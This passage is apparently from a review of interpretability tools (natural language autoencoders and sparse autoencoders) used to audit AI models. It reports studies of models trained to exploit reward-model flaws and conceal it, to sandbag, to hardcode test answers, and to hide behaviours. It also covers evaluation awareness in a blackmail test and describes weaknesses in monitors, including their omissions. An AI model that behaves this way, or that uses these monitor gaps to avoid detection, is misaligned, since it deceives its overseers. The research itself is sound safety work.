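Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested explanations in five settings where they could anticipate what information an activation would hold. For all three Claude models, the explanations became more informative as variance explained rose during training, though some gains were small. On a classification test, the NLA for Claude Opus 4.6 improved only from 83% to 86%. That NLA explained less variance throughout training than the NLAs for the two smaller models, but it did best on four of the five tests. Variance explained can therefore track progress within one training run without showing which of two models' NLAs is more informative.

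The verbalizer and reconstructor might have developed a private code that human readers could not understand. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested for this by paraphrasing the explanations, shuffling their bullet points and translating them into French. These changes lowered variance explained only slightly, so most of the useful information seems to be in the ordinary meaning of the words.

The explanations also revealed a problem that nobody had thought to look for. Early versions of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian or another language. In one such case, the explanations mentioned Russian long before the answer began and before anything in the prompt pointed to it. To find this with a probe, the researchers would have had to think of testing for Russian first. They suspected that someone had translated the prompts in some training examples but left the answers in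 the original language, and they later found such examples.

The auditing benchmark tests this ability more systematically. Its target is a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 trained to exploit flaws in reward models, which score a model's answers during training, and to hide that it does so. The model's training text included invented research documents describing 52 such flaws. An AI agent questioned the model and succeeded if it established that the model knew of these flaws as a documented phenomenon.

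Agents with an NLA could succeed without access to the model's training data. An SAE did not reliably help in any version of the test. Its latents showed individual habits, such as adding chocolate to recipes, but not the idea that connected them. Both tools were trained only on general text without the invented documents, so this is some evidence that an NLA can describe a concept too rare for an SAE to learn.

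The comparison favors the NLA in one respect, because its verbalizer began as a copy of the audited model, which had already been trained on the documents. Some of its statements could come from that training instead of from the activation. The result also depended on the layer. Explanations from NLAs trained at a layer two thirds of the way through the model mentioned particular flaws but not reward models.

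### Unstated awareness of being tested

One of Anthropic's safety tests checks whether a model will blackmail an engineer after learning that he plans to replace it and is having an affair. In one transcript, Opus 4.6 declined to blackmail him. Its written reasoning never mentioned a test, but the NLA's explanations included the phrase "this feels like a constructed scenario designed to manipulate me".

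To measure such awareness, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues took 50 random tokens from each response and generated an explanation for each token. They counted the transcript as showing awareness if an automated grader found a reference to being tested in any of the 50 explanations. The grader agreed with two of the researchers on 97% of the 186 explanations they graded by hand.

Nobody can observe the model's belief directly, so the researchers changed conditions that ought to affect it:

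| Change | Expected effect on measured awareness | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Tests instead of real use | Higher | Above 5% on 10 of 16 tests, against 4% on internal coding transcripts |
| Adding or subtracting a "being tested" direction | Higher or lower | As expected on all six tests |
| Rewriting test prompts to be more realistic | Lower | Equal or lower on all 11 tests, with some differences within noise |

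On seven of the ten tests above 5%, the model wrote nothing in its output about being tested. The 4% for real use came from two of 50 transcripts, both of them conversations about designing evaluations. The researchers treat the measure as a way to compare conditions. A figure of 20% doesn't mean the model believes it is being tested 20% of the time.

Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, object that these results would look the same if the activations tracked something else that differs between the conditions, such as artificial prompts or benchmark formatting. This objection is fair for the first and third comparisons but weaker for the second, because the direction came from comparing a control prompt with a matched prompt stating that the model is being tested.

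Adding that direction shows only that the verbalizer can report it once it is added. Subtracting it is more informative. On three alignment tests, subtraction steadily reduced the awareness the NLA had measured without intervention, so the natural signal probably lies at least partly along the same direction. Even a signal for artificial prompts could help an auditor, because a model that behaves well only on such prompts is also behaving differently under test.

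### False statements that help reconstruction

An explanation may state something false and lead an auditor to look for a danger that does not exist, or it may omit something true and leave a real danger unnoticed. Most of the experiments on NLA reliability measure false statements.

In Lek, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, one automated judge split explanations into single claims and compared them with the source text. Another judge saw only the explanation and answered questions about the text, or picked its true continuation from ten candidates. Anthropic's released NLAs did well on the second kind of test and badly on the first:

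| Model under study | Questions answered correctly | Continuation picked correctly | Claims unsupported or contradicted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 79.4% | 98.0% | 92.6% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 84.7% | 96.6% | 83.1% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 85.7% | 98.2% | 76.3% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 82.7% | 99.0% | 76.4% |

One source text ended with a singer's real name, Di'Jonn Grizzell. The explanation correctly indicated that the text was giving a real name, but it listed Kristopher Ellis, Scott Gellell and Tracy Ellzell. Two of the invented surnames resemble Grizzell, so even the wrong names may have helped the reconstructor.

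A claim about the model's internal state may still be correct even if nothing in the text supports it. But invented names and quotations are clearly false, and Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also found a substantial rate of false claims about the text. In their Claude NLAs, this rate stayed roughly flat during training. When Lek and colleagues retrained NLAs on three open models, unsupported claims and writing defects increased as reconstruction improved. The two teams used different models and judges, which may explain why their results differ. Neither team found that better reconstruction made the explanations more truthful.

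The same training made the explanations more useful. Lek and colleagues paired texts that share most of their words but have different answers, such as "Alice lent Bob a book" and "Bob lent Alice a book". They took the probability that the judge answered correctly after reading the explanation of the right text, and divided it by the probability after reading the explanation of the other text. The typical ratio rose from about two or three after the warm start to between three and eleven within a few hundred training steps.

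Lek and colleagues cite an experiment in which reconstruction depended little on whether the descriptions were true. Researchers trained two NLAs on Qwen2.5-7B, one with normal warm-start descriptions and one with descriptions in which they had asked Claude to make every statement false. Only 0.7% of the second NLA's claims were plausible, yet it reached a variance explained of 0.68, compared with 0.70 for the normal one. The normal NLA's share of plausible claims fell during reinforcement learning, from 21% after the warm start to 7.6%.

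The one accurate part of the false descriptions was the last word of the text, which Claude nearly always quoted correctly. These NLAs typically write three paragraphs, and the last is about the final token. Deleting that paragraph ruins the reconstruction, while deleting the other two hardly affects it. An NLA warm-started on only the last paragraphs reached 0.67.

*Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* (Bazzani and Mossing, 2026) reports a similar result for another model, Qwen3-8B. A reconstructor that read only the last 12 tokens of the original text, with no explanation, accounted for 64% of the variance. An NLA given the activations at 12 consecutive positions accounted for about 80%. Most of an NLA's score can therefore come from information about the last few words, which an auditor could have read in the transcript.

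### Identifying an activation without describing it correctly

If false statements worsened the reconstruction, an auditor could use the score to check an explanation. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues deleted claims one at a time. Deleting true claims increased the error more on average than deleting false ones, but the difference was too noisy to show whether a particular claim was true.

In *Train the Model, Not the Reader*, Dingeto (2026) replaced single claims with false alternatives in explanations from a released NLA for Qwen2.5-7B. Only about 2% of 1,517 specific claims noticeably affected the reconstruction when replaced. The test misses many real effects, since a similar check detected a topic known to be in the activation only 28% of the time. If that rate applied to every claim, the true figure would be nearer 7%. Paraphrasing an explanation hardly affected reconstruction, but masking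 its content words ruined it, so the explanation's general meaning seems to matter far more than its specific facts.

Some of those facts may not have been in the activation. Dingeto's probes were about a third as accurate at recovering specific facts as at recovering the general topic. We can't expect an NLA to report a name that the activation doesn't contain, but it could omit the name instead of inventing one.

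Denamganaï (2026), in *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders*, distinguishes identification, which is telling which activation an explanation belongs to, from discrimination, which is telling a true explanation of an activation from a false one. He used the reconstructor of a released NLA for Qwen2.5-7B to do both tasks. It turned each candidate explanation into a vector, and he selected the candidate whose vector was closest to the real activation. A human auditor has no access to this comparison, so the tasks should be easier with this method than for an auditor.

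In the identification test, the correct explanation scored higher than those of other activations in all 320 comparisons. In the discrimination test, another language model changed one claim in each explanation, for example from trademark compliance to copyright compliance. The original scored higher than the altered versions only 60.2% of the time. This result covers 35 conversations, and its 95% interval, 47.1% to 72.8%, includes the 50% expected by chance.

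The angles between the vectors show why the score hardly reacts. In the released NLAs, both x and x̂ have length 1, so

‖x − x̂‖² = 2 − 2 cos θ

where θ is the angle between them. The original explanations gave reconstructions about 22 degrees from the real activation, for a squared error of 0.146. Changing one claim increased the angle by an average of 0.06 degrees, which raises the squared error by only about 0.0008. Using another activation's explanation added 23.86 degrees, which roughly quadruples the squared error. Even a light paraphrase that kept every claim added 1.78 degrees, about 30 times as much as the false claim.

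The 60.2% figure is hard to interpret because Denamganaï assumes the original explanation is true. Lek and colleagues counted over 90% of the claims from the released NLA for this model as unsupported or contradicted. If the claim the editor changed was already false, the comparison is between two false explanations, and even a perfect judge of truth would have no reason to prefer the original. The tiny change in angle doesn't depend on this assumption, so it is better evidence that the score is insensitive to single claims.

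Both of these experiments and the one with false warm starts used a 7-billion-parameter model. Unsupported claims were less common in the two largest models that Lek and colleagues tested, so results from small models may exaggerate the problem for Claude. But the rate was still over 75% in a model with 70 billion parameters.

### Facts that go missing

In some transcripts of the blackmail test, Opus 4.6 wrote openly that it suspected a test, yet NLA-measured awareness was lower than the rate of these remarks. Sampling explains part of the gap. If the remark takes up 20 tokens of a 4,000-token response, a random sample of 50 tokens has only about a 22% chance of including any of them. But Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that even explanations of tokens next to the remark didn't mention the suspicion.

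Lek and colleagues prove that a true and informative statement can earn no reward at all. For activations of length 1, the lowest average squared error that any reconstructor can achieve from an explanation is

2 − 2‖μ‖

where μ is the average of all the activations that fit the explanation. Suppose that four activations are equally likely: (1, 0), (−1, 0), (0, 1) and (0, −1). Their average is (0, 0), so the best possible error is 2. An explanation that says "horizontal" rules out half of them, but (1, 0) and (−1, 0) also average to (0, 0), and the error is still 2. Real activations will seldom cancel so neatly. In general, though, the reward depends on how far a statement moves the average, which can be very little even if the statement rules out many possibilities.

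Bazzani and Mossing built three tests to measure omissions that would matter in an audit, all on Qwen3-8B:

- **Latent knowledge** tests whether explanations reveal facts that the model has trouble reporting when asked, namely a blogger's age group, the period in which a book was written and an essay writer's native language. The model itself guessed these more accurately from NLA explanations than from the original text under almost every wording of the question.
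- **Hint influence** uses multiple-choice questions in which a mark points to a wrong answer. A judge reads the explanation and estimates whether the mark caused the model's mistake. The researchers know the answer because they also ran each question without the mark.
- **Fabrication** gives the model clerical tasks that a broken tool makes impossible. When the model invents a result and doesn't disclose this, a judge checks whether the explanations describe the result as fake.

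They also used simpler tests. In one, explanations had to reveal a secret word that the model was trained to conceal. In another, the explanations had to mention a plausible method for a mathematics problem that the model answered without writing out its steps.

Fabrication scores varied too much between training runs to compare versions of the NLA. Scores on the other tests all improved sharply in the first 100 steps of reinforcement learning, but by step 500 those for historical period and mathematics had fallen, even though reconstruction was still improving. Scores for hint influence and blogger's age stayed about flat after that early gain, while the secret-word score kept improving for most of training. These results are averages over 12 runs, three for each of four versions of the NLA, so one unusual run is unlikely to explain them, but they all come from one model with 8 billion parameters.

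Bazzani and Mossing suggest three reasons why useful information may be missing from an explanation. It may not be in the activation, which would fit the flat scores. It may be in the activation but contribute too little to reconstruction, so that further training replaces it with something that contributes more. Or including it may increase the reward, but the verbalizer may not have learned to do so yet, as the steady improvement on secret words suggests.

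The second reason fits the falling scores best. Explanations of the same kind of activation contained this information at step 100, so it was available and the verbalizer could express it. The explanations were at most 150 tokens long, which leaves little room for anything that doesn't improve reconstruction. No experiment tested this account directly. If it is right, an auditor who chose the training step with the best reconstruction would get a worse tool for these two purposes.

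### Changes to the training

Bazzani and Mossing tried several remedies. One version of the NLA reads activations from 28 layers instead of one, and another adds a weighted summary of earlier positions in the text. Reading more layers helped reveal some secret words that were clearer in early layers. The summary improved scores for historical period. Neither change helped much with hint influence.

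To reduce false statements, the researchers added a reward for claims that a judge could verify and a penalty for claims it found to be wrong. When they applied this throughout training, the explanations became vague and hedged. Applying it only for 50 extra steps at the end made claims about the text substantially more accurate and did little harm on the other tests, except that the NLA became less sensitive to concepts the researchers had injected into the activations.

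Lek and colleagues changed the reconstruction task in their Flow-NLA, where the reconstructor receives the explanation and a noisy copy of the activation, and has to remove the noise. In the four-activation example, a noisy copy of (1, 0) might lie halfway between (1, 0) and (0, 1). The word "horizontal" then identifies (1, 0) as the original, so including it increases the reward, which it could not do before.

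Flow-NLA reduced the share of unsupported or contradicted claims from 84% to 72% on Qwen, from 78% to 61% on Gemma and from 81% to 73% on Apertus, another open model. Accuracy on questions about the text changed by less than one percentage point. Scores for predicting whether the model would answer, refuse or ask for clarification rose on Gemma but fell by two points on Qwen and four on Apertus. Most claims were still unsupported or contradicted on all three models, and Flow-NLA may lose some information about behavior.

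### Use in audits and monitoring

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues advise reading explanations for their themes, trusting a specific claim more if it recurs across several tokens, and confirming important findings by other methods. These precautions help with false statements but do little about omissions, because the auditor has nothing to follow up when an explanation leaves something out.

The compute an NLA needs makes omissions more likely. It writes up to about 500 tokens for each activation, so running it on every token becomes impractical for transcripts longer than about ten thousand tokens. Bazzani and Mossing tried averaging the activations over a window of tokens and explaining the average. If a feature is active on only one of 64 tokens, averaging divides its squared length by 64², or 4,096, but divides the squared length of unrelated content that varies independently from token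 to token by only about 64. A feature active on all 64 tokens keeps its full size and stands out more.

Their results follow this pattern. Averaging made secret words harder to recover, because they appeared mainly at the start of the model's turn. It made fabrications easier to detect until the window was longer than the fabricated passage. Training an NLA on averaged activations recovered some of the loss on secret words, but no single window length suited both tests.

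Anthropic already uses such tools. Bazzani and Mossing note that researchers auditing Claude Opus 4.8 during its training used NLAs to find cases where the model seemed to reason about a grader that neither the prompt nor its output mentioned. In *Interpretability team priorities update* (December 2026), Lindsey explained that Anthropic's interpretability team had turned toward present-day safety work, partly because newer models do more of their reasoning without writing it down. Anthropic now runs production monitors based on tools that translate activations into text, but the team doesn't yet consider them reliable enough to be a primary line of defense.

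## Targeted tests for safety-relevant concepts

An auditor who can name a concept in advance can check whether an SAE preserves it by collecting examples with and without the concept.

### One concept, three probes

The most direct test is to train the same kind of linear probe separately on the activation x, the reconstruction x̂ and the error vector e, then compare the three probes on new examples. A common measure is the AUROC, the probability that a probe gives a higher score to a random example with the concept than to a random example without it. An AUROC of 0.5 is equivalent to guessing, and 1 is perfect separation.

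Some of the new examples should differ in kind from the training examples. Otherwise a probe can succeed by detecting an accidental difference between examples with the concept and examples without it, such as one group containing more questions.

| Probe on x | Probe on x̂ | Probe on e | Likely meaning |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | High | Low | The reconstruction preserves the concept |
| High | High | High | The reconstruction preserves the concept, and some of it is also in the error |
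| High | Low | High | The reconstruction has lost most of what a linear probe can read |
| High | Low | Low | Reading the concept takes both parts together |
| Low | Low | Low | A linear probe can't find the concept at this layer, so the test says little about the SAE |

Both parts can score low even when their sum contains the concept. Suppose the concept has strength s, the reconstruction contains s/2 + n and the error contains s/2 − n, where n is large random noise. Each part is mostly noise, but the noise cancels when they are added, leaving exactly s.

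A quicker version keeps one probe fixed. A linear probe with direction w gives an activation x a score of w·x, which equals w·x̂ + w·e, where x̂ is the reconstruction and e is the error. *Decodability is Not Causality* (Tiwari, Davis and colleagues, 2026) splits the score this way for a probe that detects reward hacking, in this case code that passes the visible tests by hardcoding their answers. On Qwen3-8B, the probe's margin was 3.84, of which the reconstruction contributed 1.00 (26%) and the error 2.84 (74%). Removing the 50 latents that best accounted for the probe's output changed 32.7% of its predictions on reconstructions but only 2.1% on the full activations, so someone who studied only the latents would have misunderstood what this probe depends on.

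The SAE hasn't necessarily lost 74% of the information, because multiplying every score by 0.26 would not change their order or the AUROC. A probe retrained on the reconstructions might also find another direction that works.

A probe's success, on the reconstruction error or anywhere else, doesn't show that the model uses the information the probe detects. In their main experiment, Tiwari and colleagues studied a probe for true and false statements in Gemma 2 9B, which they had instructed to answer deceptively. They ranked latents by how closely they aligned with the probe, and separately by how sensitive the model's answer was to them. Only 12 latents were in the top 100 of both rankings.

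They then chose latents using half of the statements and tested them on the other half. Removing 28 latents that ranked highly on both lists changed 12.2% of the model's answers. Removing the same number that ranked highly only for the probe changed 8.5%, and removing random latents changed 1.0%. Without the held-out half, they report a larger gap in the same direction, 27% against 6%. Many of the latents most aligned with a probe have little effect on the model's behavior.

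To test whether a model uses information in the error vector e, an experimenter can replace the activation with x̂ and add back only the component of e along the probe's direction. If this restores the model's normal behavior on the relevant examples, that component affects the behavior. *SAE Interventions are Unreliable* (2026) reports evidence that the error can carry enough information about refusal to affect a model's behavior even when an intervention has suppressed the chosen latents.

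### Harmful intent under unfamiliar jailbreaks

In the best-known test of this kind on a safety-relevant concept, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind tried to detect harmful intent in prompts to Gemma 2 9B (*Negative Results for SAEs On Downstream Tasks*, 2025). They labeled a prompt harmful if the user was asking for something harmful, whether or not the model refused.

The harmful training prompts came from HarmBench, a collection of harmful requests, and the harmless ones from Alpaca, a set of ordinary instructions. The researchers added jailbreaks to some of the harmful prompts, using wording meant to make a model comply with requests it would normally refuse. They also made some alarming prompts harmless, for example by asking only how many words the text contained. This gave 4,046 training examples and 1,014 validation examples of the same kinds.

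Another 3,850 examples tested generalization. They came from other sources and included two new jailbreaks and two new ways of making a prompt harmless, such as asking the model to repeat the text in capitals.

| Input to the linear probe | AUROC, familiar kinds | AUROC, unfamiliar kinds |
|---|---|---|
| Activation | 1.0 | 0.999 |
| Reconstruction, original SAE | 0.0018 lower | 0.048 lower |
| Reconstruction, SAE tuned on chat | 0.0024 lower | 0.039 lower |

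On familiar kinds of prompt, the difference between the two probes is small. On unfamiliar kinds, the probe on activations ranks a harmless prompt above a harmful one in at most about one pair in 1,000, while the probe on the original SAE's reconstructions does so in about one pair in 20. A test limited to familiar prompts would have missed nearly all of this loss in performance.

The reconstruction may have lost information about intent in the unfamiliar prompts, or it may have kept the information in a form that a probe trained on familiar prompts didn't learn to use. Either could explain the gap. Training another probe on reconstructions of some of the unfamiliar prompts and testing it on the rest would help to separate these explanations. If it scored close to 1, the information would still be there. The size of the gap may also depend on the two new jailbreaks chosen, since thousands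 of prompts built from two templates aren't independent tests.

Smith and colleagues also trained probes on the latents themselves. A probe on the best single latent could not fit even the training data well. A probe on about 20 latents fitted the training data and did nearly as well as the probe on activations on familiar kinds of data, but it generalized distinctly worse. The researchers had expected the opposite, because they thought a probe limited to a few meaningful latents would be less likely to pick up accidental patterns.

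The original SAEs had not been trained on the model's own chat responses, so the researchers tuned them on chat data. This closed about half the gap between the probes on latents and the probe on activations, but only about a fifth of the gap for probes on the reconstruction, which narrowed from 0.048 to 0.039. Chat tuning seems to have done more to concentrate the concept in fewer latents than to restore missing information.

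Rarity in the SAE's training text doesn't seem to be the whole explanation either. The researchers added the probe's own training prompts to the tuning data, some of them repeatedly, and saw no significant difference, although the results were noisy. They suggest that harmful intent may be a mixture of many concepts in the model, that the dictionary may lack some of the necessary directions, or that the latents may represent misleading patterns just as well as the real one. They guess that more than one of these causes is involved.

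The SAE did help the researchers find a flaw in their data, though the scores don't show this benefit. One of the latents that best separated the original HarmBench and Alpaca prompts responded to question marks, because only Alpaca contained questions. The researchers removed this and other accidental differences before running the comparison, which presumably improved the probe on activations too. They still concluded, from their own and other groups' negative results, that their team should give fundamental SAE research a lower priority.

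### Other concepts and harder conditions

Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) ran a much broader test in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, using 113 yes-or-no classification datasets, mostly on Gemma 2 9B. For each dataset, they picked the method that did best on validation data, first from a set of ordinary probes and then from the same set with SAE probes added. Comparing the two choices measures how much someone would gain in practice from having an SAE. With plenty of balanced data, they picked an SAE probe for 14 datasets, and adding SAE probes slightly lowered the average test score.

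They expected latents to help more when data were poor. But SAE probes gave no average improvement with as few as two training examples, with one class making up only 5% of the data, or with up to half of the labels wrong. (A class at 5% is still 50,000 times as common as an event that occurs once in a million.)

SAE probes also tended to do worse when the test prompts differed in kind from the training prompts. One latent identified English sentences containing the phrase "living room" with an AUROC of 0.99, but its AUROC fell to 0.64 when the researchers translated the prompts into French. The latent did not activate on the French phrase. An auditor who found a latent for some dangerous request and checked it only in English could wrongly assume that it also detects the request in other languages.

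SAEs sometimes appeared to have an advantage because they were compared with a weak baseline. Probes on the last token's SAE latents beat ordinary probes on 2.2% of datasets. Taking each latent's maximum over the whole prompt raised that share to 19.6%, but it fell to 8.7% when the ordinary probes could also combine information across tokens.

Better reconstruction hasn't clearly improved these results. Kantamneni and colleagues compared eight SAE designs released between October 2023 and December 2024 and found only a slight upward trend that was not statistically significant. In a post about the work, Subhash Kantamneni and Josh Engels conclude that reconstruction loss may be a poor proxy for performance on the tasks people care about. *Rational Sparse Autoencoder* (2026) reports better reconstruction than the SAE it started from, but average probe accuracy on eight tasks only went from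 93.69% to 93.71%. This fits their conclusion, but the tasks were easy enough to leave little room for improvement, and the comparison was only a check that accuracy had not fallen.

When a latent fails on new data, the dictionary may still contain a better one. Heindrich, Torr and colleagues (2025), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Generalize?*, looked for latents that indicate whether a model can answer a question from the information it has. On the reading questions used for the search, the best latents were about 80% accurate and linear probes about 90%. The accuracy of both varied a lot on four other kinds of question, and the linear probe did badly on questions about celebrities. The researchers later found good latents for celebrities, equations and yes-or-no questions at an earlier layer, but the original search had not selected them. Combining more of the selected latents didn't solve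 the problem.

Results for deception are less discouraging. *Beyond Liars' Bench* (2026) compares activations with SAE latents for detecting several types of lie in Gemma 2 27B. The latents did not clearly improve detection overall, but they largely preserved the signal, and some probes improved in a setting where lying overlapped with other safety-related signals. The loss of the harmful-intent signal under new jailbreaks may therefore be specific to the concept, the SAE or the kind of change in the prompts.

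### Does sparse probing test completeness?

Sam Marks, a researcher at Anthropic, argued that the DeepMind results shouldn't be read as evidence about whether SAEs decompose activations completely. He said a probe on a few latents might not generalize better than an ordinary probe even if the SAE broke activations into understandable latents with nothing missing. In his view, the experiment instead tests whether classifiers generalize better when they depend on a small number of sensible concepts. One of the DeepMind researchers replied that people need to detect harmful intent, and that a large gap suggests the SAE failed to find the right concepts, whatever the reason.

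Marks's objection is right for probes on a few latents, but it doesn't apply to the probe on the reconstruction. If the reconstruction were missing nothing, x̂ would equal x and the gap would be zero. The 0.048 gap is therefore better evidence of incompleteness than the poor results from probes on one or twenty latents. Good results from a few latents would not have proved completeness, since SAEs with random directions do almost as well on common concepts.

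Another commenter pointed out that a dataset's labelers may define harmful intent differently from how the model represents it. An SAE could have a good latent for the model's version and still score badly against the labels. The commenter suggested predicting the model's behavior instead, such as whether it refuses. These labels don't require a human definition of harm, but they miss cases where the model represents the harm and complies anyway.

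### Where latents have helped

SAEs have done better at finding the cause of bad behavior that someone has already noticed. In *Debugging misaligned completions with sparse-autoencoder latent attribution*, Dupre la Tour and Mossing (2025) at OpenAI studied a model trained to give inaccurate health information that then misbehaved much more broadly. They collected 35 pairs of answers, each with one good and one bad answer to the same prompt. For every latent, they estimated how much its direction had contributed to the bad answer compared with the good one.

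Many of the top 100 latents were obviously connected to misconduct, with associated words such as "fraudulent" and "hacker". To check the estimates, the researchers changed the model's activations along each latent's direction and graded the new answers. Many of these changes made the misaligned model behave better or a normal model behave worse.

The researchers repeated the analysis on a model that sometimes endorsed users' beliefs when it shouldn't. Using 148 pairs, they found that the same latent, which responded to provocative political writing, ranked first. Amplifying it in normal models increased misaligned answers by 53% and unwanted endorsement by 40%. The researchers had not expected this common factor, which came from a dictionary trained without labels.

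The method measures how far the full activation points along a latent's direction, without using the SAE's encoder. The result therefore shows that the dictionary contains useful directions, but not that the reconstruction preserves the information along them. The method also needs examples of the bad behavior.

Choosing latents by their labels works less well. *The Secret Agenda* (2025) searched public SAEs for latents with labels such as "deception" and "dishonesty", then adjusted them while models played a game that rewarded lying. Only three adjustments affected deception. One occasionally stopped the lying but badly damaged the text, and another used a latent labeled "Articles and linking words in formal declarations".

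Goodfire's *Deploying Interpretability to Production with Rakuten* (2025) describes a commercial product in which SAE probes also outperformed ordinary ones. Goodfire, an interpretability company with a commercial interest in such results, trained probes to find names, addresses, telephone numbers and email addresses in messages to AI agents run by Rakuten, a Japanese technology company. For privacy, it trained them only on synthetic messages. On real messages, probes on SAE latents found more of the personal information than probes on activations did, and Rakuten deployed the SAE probes. A smaller model that Goodfire had fine-tuned for the task did as well by one measure and better by another.

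Goodfire suggests that its results differ from earlier ones because the change from synthetic to real data was larger, its dictionary was smaller, much of the text was Japanese, and the probes classified single tokens instead of whole prompts. The SAE computes its latents from the activation, so they cannot contain information that the activation lacks. Their advantage must come from encoding that information in a way that makes it easier to learn a rule that transfers to real data. The SAE could still lose some concepts, and personal details are much more common and explicit than hidden intentions.

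### How many examples a test needs

A random sample of three million tokens has a 95% chance of including a one-in-a-million event, but it contains only three cases on average, which is too few to train or test a probe. Even if a detector catches all of m examples, the 95% upper confidence limit on its miss rate is about 3/m.

| Goal | Examples needed | Random tokens needed, on average |
|---|---|---|
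| Train a probe on 100 examples | 100 | 100 million |
| Show that a detector misses less than 1% | about 300 | 300 million |
| Show that a detector misses less than 0.1% | about 3,000 | 3 billion |

The last two rows assume the detector makes no mistakes on the examples. Someone also has to recognize the rare cases among all those tokens, and cases from the same conversation provide less evidence than independent ones. Testers therefore have to search for relevant examples or write them.

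A set built in this way can have any proportion of positive examples, and often about half are positive. The AUROC doesn't depend on this proportion, as long as the examples are typical of their class, but many other results do. Suppose a probe detects 99% of harmful prompts and raises a false alarm on 1% of harmless ones. In a balanced set, 99% of its alarms are correct. If only one prompt in a million is harmful, about one alarm in 10,000 is correct.

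A logistic probe's stated probabilities need correcting too. If a fraction q of the training examples are positive but the true fraction is p, the correction is to add

ln(p/(1 − p)) − ln(q/(1 − q))

to the probe's log-odds. For q = 0.5 and p = 1 in a million, this is about −13.8, which turns a probability of 99.9% into one of 0.1%.

The same reweighting applies to average errors. Suppose the reconstruction error is 0.3 on harmful prompts and 0.1 on harmless ones. The average is 0.2 on a balanced set, but 0.1000002 when the prompts are weighted by their true frequencies, with one harmful prompt in a million. The weighted average is the right estimate for ordinary use, but it hides the difference between the classes that the test set was built to find, so each class needs its own figure.

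Reweighting cannot supply the true frequency of harmful intentions among users. That has to be estimated from a random sample of real use, because a set that is half harmful doesn't measure it. Reweighting also cannot make constructed examples realistic. If the writers all used the same two jailbreaks, reweighting their prompts won't show how the probe performs on a third.

Random text is still useful for the negative examples. A monitor for one-in-a-million events needs a false-alarm rate of about one in a million for half of its alarms to be correct. Showing that the rate is that low takes at least three million harmless examples with no false alarms.

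### What to report alongside the average

No single measurement catches concepts that are rare, concepts that are small and concepts that don't affect the test's predictions, so a useful report on a concept would contain several measurements on the same labeled examples:

- **Conditional error**, which removes the effect of rarity.
- **Probe gap**, the AUROC on activations minus the AUROC on reconstructions, for familiar and unfamiliar kinds of example, with the score on the error vector beside it. This can reveal the loss of a small component. If the concept holds 1% of the variance on its own tokens, losing it entirely raises the unexplained share there by only one percentage point, but the probe may fail completely.
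- **Splice effect**, measured on the behavior of interest, such as refusing, as well as on the next token.
- **Matched control**, the same measurements for a harmless concept whose examples have similar length, format and subject matter, and which a probe on activations can detect about equally well.

The control is necessary because unusual text is often harder to reconstruct, regardless of topic. *At the Edge of Understanding* (2026) reports that inputs unlike the training data tend to activate more latents and often have higher reconstruction error. A high error on jailbreak prompts might therefore come from their strange wording.

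The following invented figures show how the measurements work together. The control asks whether a chemistry question concerns acids.

| Measurement | Ordinary text | Harmful chemistry requests | Control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Variance unexplained | 10% | 25% | 24% |
| Probe gap, unfamiliar examples | – | 0.050 | 0.004 |
| KL divergence after splicing | 0.10 nats | 0.40 nats | 0.12 nats |

The SAE reconstructs chemistry prompts badly in general, so the 25% alone is weak evidence about harm. The probe gap shows a loss specific to the harmful requests, and the splice shows that the model's output changes much more on them. To test whether that loss causes the output change, the tester would add back the missing component along the probe's direction and see whether the output recovers.

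The report should also give the number of independent examples, how the tester found or wrote them, and any separate estimate of the concept's frequency. If it includes interpretability scores for the latents, it should average them both with and without weighting by firing rate. Smith and colleagues recommend the weighting because otherwise a dictionary could score well by having thousands of interpretable latents for rare word pairs while a few unintelligible ones did most of the reconstruction. The unweighted average is also needed because a latent for a rare danger has almost no effect on the weighted one.

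### Concepts that nobody thought to label

The main limit of these tests is that they all need a label. *Position* argues for using SAEs to discover unknown concepts, and a labeled test can't show how well they do that. Marks thinks discovering unexpected problems accounts for only about 35% of the expected value of interpretability. He sees more value in overseeing known kinds of thinking for which nobody can build a clean dataset, for example by telling whether a model reports what it believes or what it expects a person to believe. The three-probe test would be hard to run in those cases too.

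A partial answer is to plant a concept without telling the auditor what it is. Whoever planted it has the labels, but the auditor still has to discover what to look for.

In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) built 56 models for this purpose, most of them harder to expose just by asking. They trained each of 14 hidden behaviors, such as secretly favoring one country's interests, into Llama 3.3 70B in four ways. An AI agent then investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools and succeeded if one of its ten final guesses described the behavior. It succeeded in 35.5% of runs with ordinary conversation alone and in 58.0% with the best tool, which generated many varied openings for the model to continue. SAEs gave little benefit on any type of model.

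SAEs did help in one case. When a model was skeptical of AI regulation, the agent identified this in 1 of 16 runs without an SAE and in 8 of 16 with one, after seeing latents related to AI governance and criticism of government. If the SAE made no difference, an improvement that large would occur in about one comparison in 130, and the researchers could choose their example from 56 models. The result could therefore be luck, but the relevance of the latents makes that less likely. Three other tools did better on the same model, with 14 or 15 successes.

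A failed audit doesn't show that the SAE lost the behavior. On a model that hardcoded the answers to programming tests, the SAE produced latents about the format of competitive programming problems, but the agent kept asking general questions about puzzles and code. The tool also showed only the 50 most active latents at each token of 50 generic prompts, and it discarded tokens whose latents had no common theme. Either step could have removed a latent that was faint or fired only in special circumstances. Whoever planted the behavior has labels for it, so running the three probes on it would show whether the failure came from the dictionary, the selection of latents or the auditor.

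In an earlier exercise, described in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025), one team trained models to sandbag, or deliberately underperform on tests, and another team tried to identify them. The second team didn't use SAEs, but the researchers tried them afterward, when they already knew which models were sandbagging. The two sandbagging models had active latents for programming errors, hedging and refusal. A latent for acknowledging possibly incorrect information was more active on tests where a model was sandbagging, but it tracked the amount of sandbagging only weakly and was not among the most active latents.

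The original, honest model could have raised a false alarm, because its most active latent on the tests was for refusing unethical requests even though it refused nothing. The researchers still disagreed about whether SAEs would have helped the auditors.

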